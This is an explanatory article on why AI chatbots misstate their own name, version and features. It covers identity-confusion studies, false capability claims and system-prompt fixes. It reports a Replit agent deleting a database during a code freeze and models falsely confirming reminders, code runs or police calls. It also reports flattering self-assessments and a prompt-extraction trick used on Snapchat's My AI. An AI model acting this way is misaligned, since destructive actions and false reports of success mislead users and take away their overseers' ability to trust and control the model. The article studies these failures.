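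Musk wrote that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". When The Daily Beast asked xAI for comment, the company pointed to that reply.

Musk did not say what the error was, so the real cause is unknown. Two of Grok's explanations are compatible, since the "inappropriate posts" could have been the ones about Gaza. But the denial was false, and Grok had no announcement from X or xAI to support any of the reasons it gave. PC Gamer's *AI chatbot once again transforms from super genius into stupid tool* argues that Grok repeated the kind of reason a person might give for a suspension. A model might describe a typical settings menu in the same way.

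The wording of the questions may have mattered too. Most users who asked why X had suspended the account got a cause, but the one who asked whether X had suspended it got a denial. This is only suggestive, because there are so few examples and every reply involves some randomness.

The answer in The Hill was the best of the four because it included the caveat that there was no official statement. But it also cited Grok's own earlier posts as a source for the Gaza explanation, which made an unsupported guess look as if it had evidence behind it.

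### Confessions on request

News coverage of both incidents relied heavily on what the chatbots wrote about themselves. Many of the Replit agent's most quotable lines were answers to leading questions. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during the freeze. It agreed and listed its offences, and later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When prompted to score its behaviour on a scale of data catastrophes, it gave itself 95 out of 100. Lemkin could see that the data was gone, but the only evidence that the agent panicked is its own text.

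In January 2026, Reuters, CNBC and other outlets reported in headlines that Grok had apologised for generating sexualised images of minors and was fixing its safeguards. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* traced the apology to a user who had asked Grok to write "a heartfelt apology note". When another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that too. The apology included a claim that xAI, Grok's vendor, was reviewing the matter, but Techdirt found no evidence that xAI was changing anything. Reuters later changed its headline and added more reporting.

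In *Do not yell at the language model*, the software engineer Goedecke advises programmers not to force a model to admit its mistakes.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

People who take a chatbot's confession at face value presumably think it has special knowledge of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this by asking models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. It used 12 model entries from six labs: six small or mid-sized models, and three leading models entered twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The evaluations covered demographic bias, giving in to pressure, ability, cheating on tasks, misuse of tools, lying and several kinds of misconduct by agents.

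Each evaluation has a set of conditions. In the test of giving in to pressure, a condition is a school or university subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer after the user pushed back. They then asked the model how often it would do so and compared the two sets of rates using Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(ŷᵢ − ŷ mean)(yᵢ − y mean) / √[Σ(ŷᵢ − ŷ mean)² × Σ(yᵢ − y mean)²]

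where yᵢ is the measured rate in condition i and ŷᵢ is the predicted one. A score of +1 means that predictions and behaviour rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means that they move in opposite directions. The measure ignores the overall level, so a model that halved every true rate would still score +1. If a model gave the same prediction for every condition, the researchers scored it as 0. Llama 3.3 70B did this in the pressure test, where it predicted that it would never give in.

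| Information given | Source and subject of the prediction | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
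| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | +0.35 |

When the models were given only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. Showing them the exact items raised the correlation to r = +0.24, which is still low. In a single comparison, an r of that size would account for about 6% of the variation. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well, at +0.28, though the difference is within the margin of error. Blandfort and Pawar also found that each model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at +0.27 and with other models' behaviour at +0.25.

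There was something to know, despite the low scores. In the tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, up to about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. The figure was only about 4% in the ability test, because models mostly find the same subjects hard.

The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was that its answers became more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, models that saw only a description estimated their own rates to be 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those of AI agents in general. The leading models' self-reports were not significantly better than the small models', although the study could not rule out a modest improvement.

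Blandfort and Pawar suggest that text about AI assistants gives models a shared picture of how such assistants behave. Nothing in pre-training or in training on human preferences rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

The study is about behaviour, not prices or menus, and it warns that models may act differently when they detect a test. Still, it makes special knowledge of product facts look very unlikely. A model's behaviour at least arises from its own parameters, whereas the vendor's price list and settings menu do not, so even a model with excellent insight into itself could not find them there.

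### What a model can learn about itself

This does not mean that everything a model states about itself is a guess. In the same study, predictions based on the exact items added a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, which made them better at predicting the behaviours in those records. The improvement did not spread broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so a model could end up describing an earlier version of itself.

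Binder and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained models to predict properties of the models' own responses and interpreted the results as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar note that this work studied single responses, while their own studied behaviour across many situations, so both findings could be right.

Models also have some usable information about how likely they are to be wrong. Larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are correct, according to work by Kadavath and colleagues cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. In OpenAI data that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, but matched it less closely afterwards. A developer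 that rewarded abstention could therefore make use of this information.

Accurate statements about a product require only information from post-training or the context, not this kind of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar similarly argue that a system that could look up its own record could describe its behaviour accurately without introspection.

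## Wrong answers about which model is speaking

Language models get their own name, maker or version wrong, especially when nothing in the context states them. These should be the easiest product facts to get right, since they fit on one line and the vendor knows them for certain.

*Some models don't identify with their official name*, a March 2026 survey, asked 102 models plain questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese, with no system prompt. The post gives two figures, 36 and 38, for the number of models that named a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate of misidentification, at 77%. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a rate of 39% and introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such errors in English, but in Chinese it called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another.

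Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, tells customers that it is "expected behavior" for a model to misidentify itself. A model can name itself correctly only by chance unless its training or the context supplies the name.

### Where the wrong names come from

One likely cause is that the web contains many replies from other assistants, and a model trained on them may learn that an AI assistant, when asked its name, answers "ChatGPT". In a statement included in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek wrote that some web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that it had not included them on purpose. These pages may be why DeepSeek's models call themselves ChatGPT, but confirming this would require comparing models trained with and without them.

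Developers also deliberately train models on other models' outputs, which is called distillation. A model trained on Claude's replies could learn to call itself Claude. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. DeepSeek's researchers, facing a similar suspicion about OpenAI, told referees that their R1 model did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Even where distillation took place, the claim that it caused a model to give a particular wrong name is an inference.

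Wrong version numbers probably have a simpler cause, the gap between a model's training cutoff and its launch. Microsoft notes that GPT-4, for example, could be expected to name GPT-3 as OpenAI's latest model. Post-training can teach the new name, but apparently not always reliably. In the forum thread *Cursor indicates Sonnet 4.5 in output while Sonnet 4.6 is selected*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept calling itself 4.5. According to the reply, the model was hallucinating and Cursor had sent the request to the right model.

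Sometimes the trained network cannot determine which model is speaking, even in principle, because two products use the same network. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model. They differ in their safety measures and in who may use them.

The best-demonstrated cause is API use without a system prompt. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o the same four questions in the ChatGPT web app and through the API, including which version of Claude it was. In the app, where the system prompt began with ChatGPT's name, GPT-4o corrected the researchers every time. Through the API, with no system prompt, it routinely answered that it was "based on Claude 2.0". It denied being Claude in only one of 20 replies, where it said it was GPT-3.

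Gemini 2.0 Flash also usually agreed that it was Claude. The question included a false name and the models accepted it, much as they accept a feature that doesn't exist. But each model mostly rejected the suggestion that it was the other, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation. Four models that reason step by step did much better, giving the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, though none gave its exact model name.

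Anthropic advises API developers who want Claude to identify itself correctly to put its name and version in the prompt.

### Seven of 27 models in 2024

The first systematic study of the problem came from Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. They called it identity confusion and divided it into six types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Self-identification | GPT-4 answers that it is GPT-3 |
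| Reference | Another company's model gives out a link to OpenAI's API |
| Capabilities | A general text model answers that it can make medical diagnoses |
| Profile | A model gives a vague or wrong account of its purpose or design |
| Relationship | A model with no link to OpenAI answers that it is affiliated with OpenAI |
| Creation | Google's Gemini-Pro answers that Baidu created it |

Li and colleagues asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions, often in a language other than the main language of the model's home country, and had another language model classify the replies. Seven models (26%) showed identity confusion. Only four of the six types of identity confusion appeared. Creation confusion made up 63% of the cases, and profile and relationship confusion were also common. Wrong names and wrong links were almost absent, which they attribute to vendors having fixed the errors that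 had attracted the most attention.

Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, supports that explanation. It had earlier appeared to identify OpenAI as its developer and had sent a user to OpenAI's developer site. By the time of the study, it answered every identity question with the same introduction, which gave its correct name and maker.

To find the cause, the researchers compared how the models write. They counted parts of speech in the models' answers to the same questions and measured the distance between each pair of models:

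d = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two models' figures for part of speech i. Two versions of GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart. Some models from different companies also looked alike on one set of questions, but they diverged on others. The confused models that the researchers could test wrote differently from the models they named. Li and colleagues concluded that the confusion came from hallucination and not from copying.

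That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The comparison is a reasonable way to check whether a company has put its own label on someone else's model, but a poor way to detect distillation, in which one network learns from another model's replies. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) tried to identify the "teacher" of distilled models and found that similarity between outputs was unreliable, although recurring grammatical templates gave a fairly strong signal. Calling the error a hallucination also does not explain why a model names one company rather than another.

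### Indirect questions in STEMMA

A vendor can train a model to answer "Who are you?" correctly, but the model may still give another name when the question takes an unusual form. Krishna and Jain (2026) tested this on 16 models in *STEMMA*, published in August. They wrote 12 prompts that hid a question about the model's name, developer or country in formats such as a story, a puzzle or an image. They ran each prompt in ten separate conversations, but skipped the three image prompts for text-only models.

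Three AI agents ran the test. One questioned the model, and a second decided whether the reply had answered the question. If it hadn't, the first agent asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions. The third agent then judged the whole conversation. The strict rate is the share of conversations in which the model directly claimed a wrong identity. The lenient rate also counts conversations in which the model gave a wrong identity as a guess or as part of a role.

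| Model | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 82% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74% | 92% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 66% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast, Llama-3.3-70B | Near zero | Near zero |

When models named another company as their developer, it was most often Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

These figures do not show how often an ordinary user would get a wrong name. In the March survey, plain questions produced rates of 39% for Kimi K2.5 and 27% for Step 3.5 Flash, much lower than their strict rates of 61% and 66% in STEMMA.

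The scoring was also imperfect. No human labelled the conversations, and when Krishna and Jain checked a sample, they found the judge had been inconsistent about which wrong answers were direct. This inconsistency affects the strict rate more than the lenient one, but the lenient rate includes some answers that a model may have given only to play along with a story.

Hidden system prompts may also have skewed the comparison between models. Krishna and Jain reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The March survey also used OpenRouter, but it left out 25 models, including Grok 4.1 and MiniMax-M2.5, because every available provider was adding a hidden system prompt. If providers were still doing this during STEMMA, Grok's near-zero score may partly reflect a prompt that stated its name.

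### Models told that they are another model

Lehr and colleagues showed how much a single line in the system prompt can affect which name a model treats as its own. Through the API, they told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash either their true names or a rival's, as in "You are Gemini Flash, a large language model trained by Google." They then asked the model to write one of two model names after each word in a list that included "I", "mine" and "they". A model that has taken on the assigned name should put it next to "I" and "mine". A second list, with words such as "love" and "war", measured which name the model favoured.

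| Model and false name | Trials in which the model mostly identified with the false name | Answers favouring its real name when told the truth | Answers favouring its real name when told the false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as Gemini | 227 of 240 | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o as Claude | 240 of 240 | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini as ChatGPT | 108 of 240 | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini as Claude | 233 of 240 | 89.5% | 11.8% |

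A score of 50% means no preference, and GPT-4o scored close to that without a system prompt. Gemini resisted only the name ChatGPT, identifying with its real name 78 times in those trials and splitting evenly 54 times.

When Lehr and colleagues told both models that they were Kingo, a model the researchers had made up, both strongly favoured Kingo over their real names, so the preference did not depend on anything they had learned about the rival. The assigned name also affected how the models rated job candidates who praised one model over another, and security software and medical chatbots that ran on one or the other. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly higher, though often by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

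Lehr and colleagues argue that this is a real bias rather than role-play, because telling the models to be neutral barely reduced it. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a model could keep playing a role while claiming to be neutral. The distinction hardly matters for questions about identity, because the name in the system prompt can override what the model learned in training either way. A vendor can therefore correct a wrong name with one sentence, and a company that builds on someone else's model can replace the name just as easily.

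This can also make a correct answer confusing. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a thread on Google's developer forum about its coding app Antigravity, a user reported that Claude Opus had called itself Sonnet 4. Another user replied that they had asked the same question and got "I'm Antigravity", the product's name.

### Switching models in mid-conversation

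Even a model with the right name in its system prompt can give a wrong answer if the conversation contains a different name. Suppose a user of Anthropic's app asks Claude Opus 5 which model it is, and it answers correctly. The user then switches to Claude Fable 5.1 in the same chat and asks, "Didn't you say you were Opus 5?"

Fable 5.1 now has its own name in its system prompt and the name Opus 5 in an earlier reply that looks like one of its own. It could wrongly repeat the old name to stay consistent, or wrongly apologise for the earlier answer, which was correct when Opus 5 gave it. A user who saw that apology might reasonably stop trusting the model's answers about itself.

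In its prompt of 1 September 2026, Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 that people can switch models during a conversation, so earlier messages that give a different model name or knowledge cutoff "may be accurate". If an earlier message names Opus 5, a good reply would be that Fable 5.1 is answering now and that Opus 5 may have written the earlier message if the user switched models.

The word "may" is needed because the note does not record whether a switch happened, and the earlier reply could also have been an ordinary mistake. If the user asks which model wrote a summary ten messages ago, Fable 5.1's name and this note don't provide enough information to answer. The app would have to label each message with the model that produced it.

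### A wrong name as evidence of copying

When a model gives the wrong name, people often suspect more than a missing line of text. Li and colleagues surveyed 208 users of language models, and 30% thought identity confusion arose because the model may have plagiarised another. Respondents' willingness to keep using a model fell by 35% to 41%, depending on the type of confusion, compared with 14% for a model that got a simple number comparison wrong.

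A wrong name is weak evidence of copying because it can arise in many other ways. If a wrong name proved copying, Claude Sonnet 4.6's Chinese answers would show that Anthropic had copied both OpenAI and DeepSeek, and GPT-4o's API answers would show that OpenAI had copied Anthropic. A wrong name does show that neither training nor the context gave the model a stable identity in that conversation. A high rate of one particular name is somewhat more informative, and could justify a closer look at how the developer trained the model. Krishna and Jain, who hoped to detect distillation, describe their results as correlative and not as concrete evidence.

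A correct name doesn't show that a developer avoided training on other models' outputs, either. The strict rate in STEMMA fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect the developers strengthened the models' identity training. If so, the newer models could have learned as much from other models' outputs as the older ones did.

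Habits that nobody thought to correct are better evidence of a model's identity than the name it gives. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color". Most models give similar answers, but each has some unusual ones that it tends to repeat. The method compares these with answers collected earlier from known models and ignores what the model calls itself. The researchers tested 96 API services, and 92 matched the model they were supposed to be running. Of the other four, one was consistent with a different reasoning setting, two remained unexplained, and one was running a substitute model.

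## Wrong answers about what the assistant can do in this app

A model that gives its own name correctly may still be wrong about what it can do in a particular app. Web search, memory, file uploads and access to the user's location are features of the deployment that the vendor or developer connects to the model, so the same model can have all of them in one app and none in another.

In 2023, OpenAI released a tool for running Python code with GPT-4, first as an option for Plus subscribers and later as a default feature (O'Brien, Santos Alves et al., 2025, *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*). In the same period, a free public chat page offered GPT-4 with no tools. The correct answer to "Can you run this code?" therefore depended on the app, the user's plan and the month. Training could not teach GPT-4 the answer, because the trained network can be identical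 in every app. ChatGPT's built-in tools still depend on the user's subscription and settings, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT capabilities overview*.

Assistants make two opposite mistakes about features. They can claim an ability that the app lacks, or deny one that it has.

### A reminder that nobody set

A user of the free chat page asked the model to set a reminder to call someone in two days. The model replied that it had set one for 2pm, but the page had no reminder tool.

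In an app with a reminder tool, the model writes a request to the tool, the software sets the reminder and returns a result, and the model writes a message confirming that the reminder is set. Without the tool, nothing can set the reminder, but the model can still write the confirmation because it is only text. A confirmation is also the usual reply when someone asks for a reminder, which probably makes it a likely continuation.

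O'Brien and colleagues found this case in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the replies. The chat page's public source code shows that the page gave the models no tools, files or web access, so the researchers could tell when a user assumed a feature that did not exist.

They started with 11,429 English-language conversations containing Python code and used language models to pick out likely cases. They read 754 of these and found 450 in which a user's request assumed the assistant had an ability it lacked. Some conversations appear in more than one row below.

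| Ability the user assumed | Conversations | Example of a request | Share with an explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 221 | Look at a website about a software library | 25.3% |
| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | Compute an integral | 25.9% |
| Running code | 84 | Run a program and test whether it works | 35.7% |
| Producing images, audio or other non-text output | 62 | Draw a picture of a mathematical function | 62.9% |
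| Remembering earlier conversations | 8 | Repeat a message from an earlier session | Not reported |
| Using the user's own computer | 7 | Copy code to the clipboard | Not reported |
| Knowing the latest software versions | 6 | Update code for the newest OpenAI API | 0% |
| Clearing the session on command | 5 | "clear" | 0% |

Only 30.7% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal such as "I cannot". In some of the others, the model added a caveat or offered a program the user could run. But it also claimed to have reviewed a library's code on GitHub, presented invented output as the result of running a program, and linked to a screenshot that did not exist. In a chess-style game, a user asked it to call a random function, and it reported that the function had returned 3. When the user later asked how it had done this, it replied that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples".

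One user shared links to two data files and asked the model to compare them. The model asked for the files as attachments, but when the user asked how to attach them, it said it could not receive uploads.

False claims may be especially persistent when users can't see the failure. Of 144 users who assumed web access, 26 did so in more than one conversation, whereas none of the 62 who asked for images or other non-text output did. The study identified users by their internet addresses, which is imprecise. Users can easily see that a picture is missing, but they may mistake an invented summary of a web page for a real one. O'Brien and colleagues also note that users who got a clear refusal may instead have left.

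The study can't show how common these errors are today. The models are old, some users may have been testing the chatbot, and the screening will have missed some cases. The refusal rates for calculations, code and images may also be too high, because the researchers left out conversations where the user seemed content to get a program instead.

### The water-park assistant that calls the police

Newer models make similar claims when a developer gives them a role but no tools. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) tested eight models in June and July 2026. The system prompt assigned each model a role, such as assistant at a water park, and a user then described an injury or a dispute. The models could only write text, but one, playing a flight attendant's assistant, offered to "gently fan your arm with my hand". Lee counted a reply as a false claim if the model presented itself as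 able to take a real-world action, such as calling the police or sending paramedics, but not if it told the user to call the police.

The study ran 17 scripted situations 100 times each per model, for a total of 13,600 sessions. Most situations had one version in which a single person asked for help and another in which several people argued in front of the assistant. The first two columns of figures below show averages across six situations set at a water park, bar, restaurant, park and library. The last column shows the average across two arguments between partners that turned violent.

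| Model | One person asks for help | Several people argue | Partners argue violently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 97% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16% | 44% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 18% | 77% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 93% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 34% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 98% | 29% |
| Mistral Large | 4% | 81% | 6% |

The column for one person is closest to ordinary use of a chat app, but its averages hide large differences. When one person complained about an injury in a fight over a poolside spot, seven of the eight models made false claims in 57% to 100% of sessions, while Mistral Large made none.

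These rates do not measure how often a model stated that help was already on its way, because Lee also counted offers such as "do you want me to call the staff?" when the model had no way to call anyone. Such an offer is less dangerous than a false report that the police are coming, but a user who accepts it could still wait for help that nobody has called.

Lee suggests that the models infer their abilities from their assigned role. A real water-park assistant could contact security, so a model in that role writes as if it could too. Some companies connect assistants to systems that alert staff, and in those deployments the claim could be true.

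The violent arguments between partners produced far fewer false claims. Lee attributes this to safety training, which gives models a ready response to domestic violence, such as referring the user to a crisis line. When one partner asked for help alone, none of the eight models made a false claim, and each gave a crisis line in at least 76% of sessions. But when both partners were present and one used a knife, five models never gave a crisis line and still made false claims in at most 6% of sessions, so something other than the referral must have kept their rates low.

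Lee also tested whether having a capable human present would help. In one version of a scene on a plane, a passenger with a coffee burn asked the model for help. In another, a crew member asked on the passenger's behalf. With the crew member present, the rate fell from 33% to 0% for Llama and from 95% to 35% for Qwen. It stayed at 0% for Claude and GPT and rose for the other four models, most of all for Grok, from 0% to 100%. Having someone to delegate to seems to help some models, but it is not a dependable fix.

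Lee proposes that developers state in the deployment what the assistant cannot do. This seems sensible, but the study did not test it. The study also used only one wording for each situation, so different wording might give quite different rates.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Conversations tended to continue for longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities. The participants were not a representative sample, and this is a correlation, so the false claims may not have caused the conversations to continue.

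### Snapchat's My AI and the user's location

The best-known early case of the opposite mistake, denying something the app could do, involved Snapchat. In April 2023, Snap announced that it would offer My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's models, to all 750 million of Snapchat's monthly users. Kahn and Robison (2023), in *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location*, described screenshots, viewed more than a million times, in which the chatbot told a user that it didn't know their location and then told them where to find the nearest McDonald's. The reporters got similar results themselves.

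David An, a software developer and mathematics student, got My AI to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore them and then asking for their first lines. The text included the user's city and local time, and an instruction not to mention the location "unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue". Text obtained this way may be inaccurate, but Snap also wrote in its description of My AI that the assistant had access to users' city-level location.

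Kahn and Robison wrote that Snap seemed to have told the chatbot to deny having the information. The instruction An found is weaker. It discourages mentioning the location but doesn't call for a denial. The model may have combined it with a standard reply from its training, in which assistants without location data say they have none. That would explain why the model denied having the location when users asked about it directly, but used it when they asked for a restaurant, which made it relevant.

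A Snap spokesperson said that My AI might give location-based responses if the user had allowed Snapchat to use their location, and called it "an experimental chatbot" that could sometimes be wrong. This explains how My AI could use the location, but not why it denied having it.

Some users accused My AI of lying or gaslighting. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, objected that lying requires intent, which chatbots don't have. She still thought it "very reasonable" to expect a chatbot to describe its privacy settings accurately, and said that Snap could better explain what information it collects.

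Her objection is a good reason to focus on Snap, which chose what data to put in the context and how the model should treat it. The false denial was a problem for users whether or not anyone intended it. Someone who believed it might have left location sharing on, thinking the chatbot could not use it.

### Tools that load only on request

My AI had the information in its context. A model can also deny an ability because the relevant tool is missing from its context, even though the app offers it.

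Tool descriptions take up space in the context, so an app with many tools may load only some of them at the start. The others are deferred, meaning their descriptions stay outside the context until the model searches for them. If a user asks Claude to check a calendar and the calendar tool is deferred, Claude sees no calendar tool and may answer "I don't have access to your calendar" when a search might have found it.

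Anthropic addressed this in the system prompt it published for Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. A section called "capability_check" instructs Claude to use the tool_search tool before concluding that it lacks access to the user's location, memory, calendar, files or past conversations. Claude may state that it has no access only if the search finds no matching tool.

The section also covers requests to act in another system, such as setting a reminder or sending a message. Claude should first look for a connected service that can perform the action, and offer a draft only if there is none. Anthropic says that writing the draft "is not completing the task". A model following this instruction would have handled the WildChat user's reminder request properly.

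In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) asked Claude to list its tools. Claude named 23, including tool_search and tools for weather, maps and past chats. None of the names refers to a calendar or the user's location, which we would expect if tools for these exist but are deferred. This is weak evidence, because a model wrote the list and Anthropic does not publish the tool descriptions that would confirm it.

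By 9 November, Anthropic had replaced the section with one called "tool_discovery". Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) tells the model that "the visible tool list is partial" and that it should treat a search as free. This is probably clearer for the model because it explains why a tool missing from the list may still be available. The new section drops the warning about drafts.

The instruction prevents a denial only when a search can find the tool. If the user has switched off past-chat search, or their plan doesn't include it, a tool search might find nothing. "I can't search your old chats" would then be correct for that session, but it could leave the user thinking Claude has no such feature. A better answer would use the prompt's list of settings to add that the feature exists and may be off.

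Anthropic has not published figures on how much the instruction reduces false denials, and it is unclear how widely the company uses it. The prompt published for Claude Opus 5 on 9 November contains no such instruction, but the unpublished versions that Anthropic uses in other chats may include it.

### Trying the action instead of asking

OpenAI's help article on ChatGPT's features advises users to try an action, such as saving a note to memory, instead of asking whether ChatGPT can do it. According to the article, ChatGPT will confirm the action if memory is available and will otherwise reply that memory is unavailable.

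Trying the feature is a good way to catch a false denial. A user whose assistant wrongly says it can't make images may still get one by asking for it. Replit's agent claimed that a rollback was impossible, but trying it would have shown the customer that it worked.

Trying an action is less reliable for catching a false claim, because the model may report success when nothing has happened. The WildChat user who asked for a reminder was already following OpenAI's advice, in effect, and got a false confirmation. ChatGPT is more capable than that chat page was, but a confirmation from any assistant is still only text. The user has to look for a result that the model could not have produced by writing a plausible reply:

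| Feature | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | "I've saved that" | The note appears in the memory settings, or a new chat can recall it |
| Reminders | "I've set a reminder" | The reminder appears in the app that should hold it |
| Web search | A summary of a linked page | Details from a page published that day, which the user can check |
| Running code | The right output for a short program | The exact product of two very long numbers, checked with a calculator |
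| Images | A description or a link | The picture itself |

A simple test of an app's features can mislead even when the model answers correctly. For example, a model can often predict the output of a three-line program without running it, so a correct result does not show that the app can run code.

When ChatGPT wrongly denies having memory, OpenAI suggests typing "Forget all previous context" and "You now have access to memory". OpenAI says these lines help ChatGPT "re-evaluate the current chat configuration accurately", but if memory is off, the second line could lead the model to claim falsely that it has saved a note.

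In a similar case in WildChat, a user asked the model to decode a cipher, and it declined. When the user insisted that it could produce the output, the model replied that it could "run a simulation of the code in my environment", although it had no such environment. The exchange shows that a model can make a false claim about its abilities when a user challenges its refusal. However, this is a single exchange with an older model, and OpenAI gives no figures for how ChatGPT responds to the line OpenAI suggests.

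Starting a new chat, which OpenAI also recommends, is safer because it removes the earlier denial from the conversation without adding a statement that may be untrue. Typing "Forget all previous context" doesn't remove anything, because the model can still read the earlier messages.

Trying an action is also a poor test when the action has consequences. Saving a note to memory is harmless and easy to undo. But OpenAI's "dots" are agents that manage tasks and connect to a user's apps. A user should not test whether such an agent can send email by asking it to email a client. They could send the test message to themselves, or check the settings to see which apps are connected. O'Brien and colleagues likewise recommend that apps show their features somewhere outside the chat.

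## Product facts written into the system prompt

A vendor can give an outdated model current product facts without retraining it by writing them into the system prompt. Staff write a short text naming the model, the vendor's other models and products, and the features users can switch on or off, and the app places it before every conversation. When a product changes, staff edit the text, and new conversations use the new version.

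On 9 November 2026, for example, Anthropic changed "Fable 5.1" to "Fable 5.2" in the prompt for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's knowledge is reliable only to the end of May, so its training could not have covered Fable 5.2, but the updated prompt let it name the new model. The prompt also gives "claude-fable-5-2", the string developers use to call the model through the API, so a programmer who asks Opus 5 for code in the Claude app should get a current model name instead of a retired one.

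### When the prompt contradicts the training

Editing the system prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If the training text called an older model Anthropic's latest thousands of times and the prompt names a newer one once, both affect the reply. The reply usually matches the prompt when the user asks for exactly the fact it states. In van Adrichem and colleagues' study, for example, naming a different year in the system prompt nearly always changed the year models gave.

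The prompt has much less influence on details that that fact only implies. The same edit hardly ever changed the year implied by the models' verb tenses. Similarly, most of the models that Phan and Nguyen tested without step-by-step reasoning still gave mainly old Vietnamese provinces when the system prompt included the current date.

A single updated line about a product could therefore correct one answer and leave a related one wrong. Opus 5's prompt lists Fable 5.2 among the most recent models, so Opus 5 should name it when a user asks what is new. If the user instead asks which Claude model would suit a week-long coding project, the answer would depend on both that listing and everything Opus 5 learned about models released before June, and Opus 5 could easily recommend one of those. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used a vendor's product text.

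More detailed text seems to work better. Current information about Google's models and SDKs was enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro to succeed on nearly all of Google's coding requests.

Anthropic specified how Claude should answer questions about the suspension of two models, where a wrong answer would have been embarrassing. On 12 June 2026, it suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released three days earlier, to comply with US export controls. It restored access on 1 July. These events came after Opus 5's cutoff, so the model might have denied the suspension if a user asked about it. The prompt gives the dates and a link to Anthropic's statement, and Anthropic adds that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Willison describes the passage as a way to keep Claude from giving incorrect answers about the export controls.

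A model that follows its prompt closely will also repeat the vendor's mistakes. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, found that it complies more often than recent Claude models with some system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false. An outdated product fact is harder for a model to resist than a claim it knows to be false, because the model usually has no newer information to compare it with.

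### Anthropic's product section

Anthropic publishes an archive of system prompts for its Claude apps, so readers can compare the product text across versions. Anthropic now gives "current models and products" as its example of what the prompt supplies, but in an earlier edition of the page the example was the current date.

Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 already included product text in October 2025, beginning with the model's name and family. This text grew quickly in 2026. The table covers the Opus models.

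| Date in 2026 | Model | Contents new since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | Starting point: three current models with their API strings, Claude Code, Cowork, and test versions of the agents for Chrome, Excel and PowerPoint |
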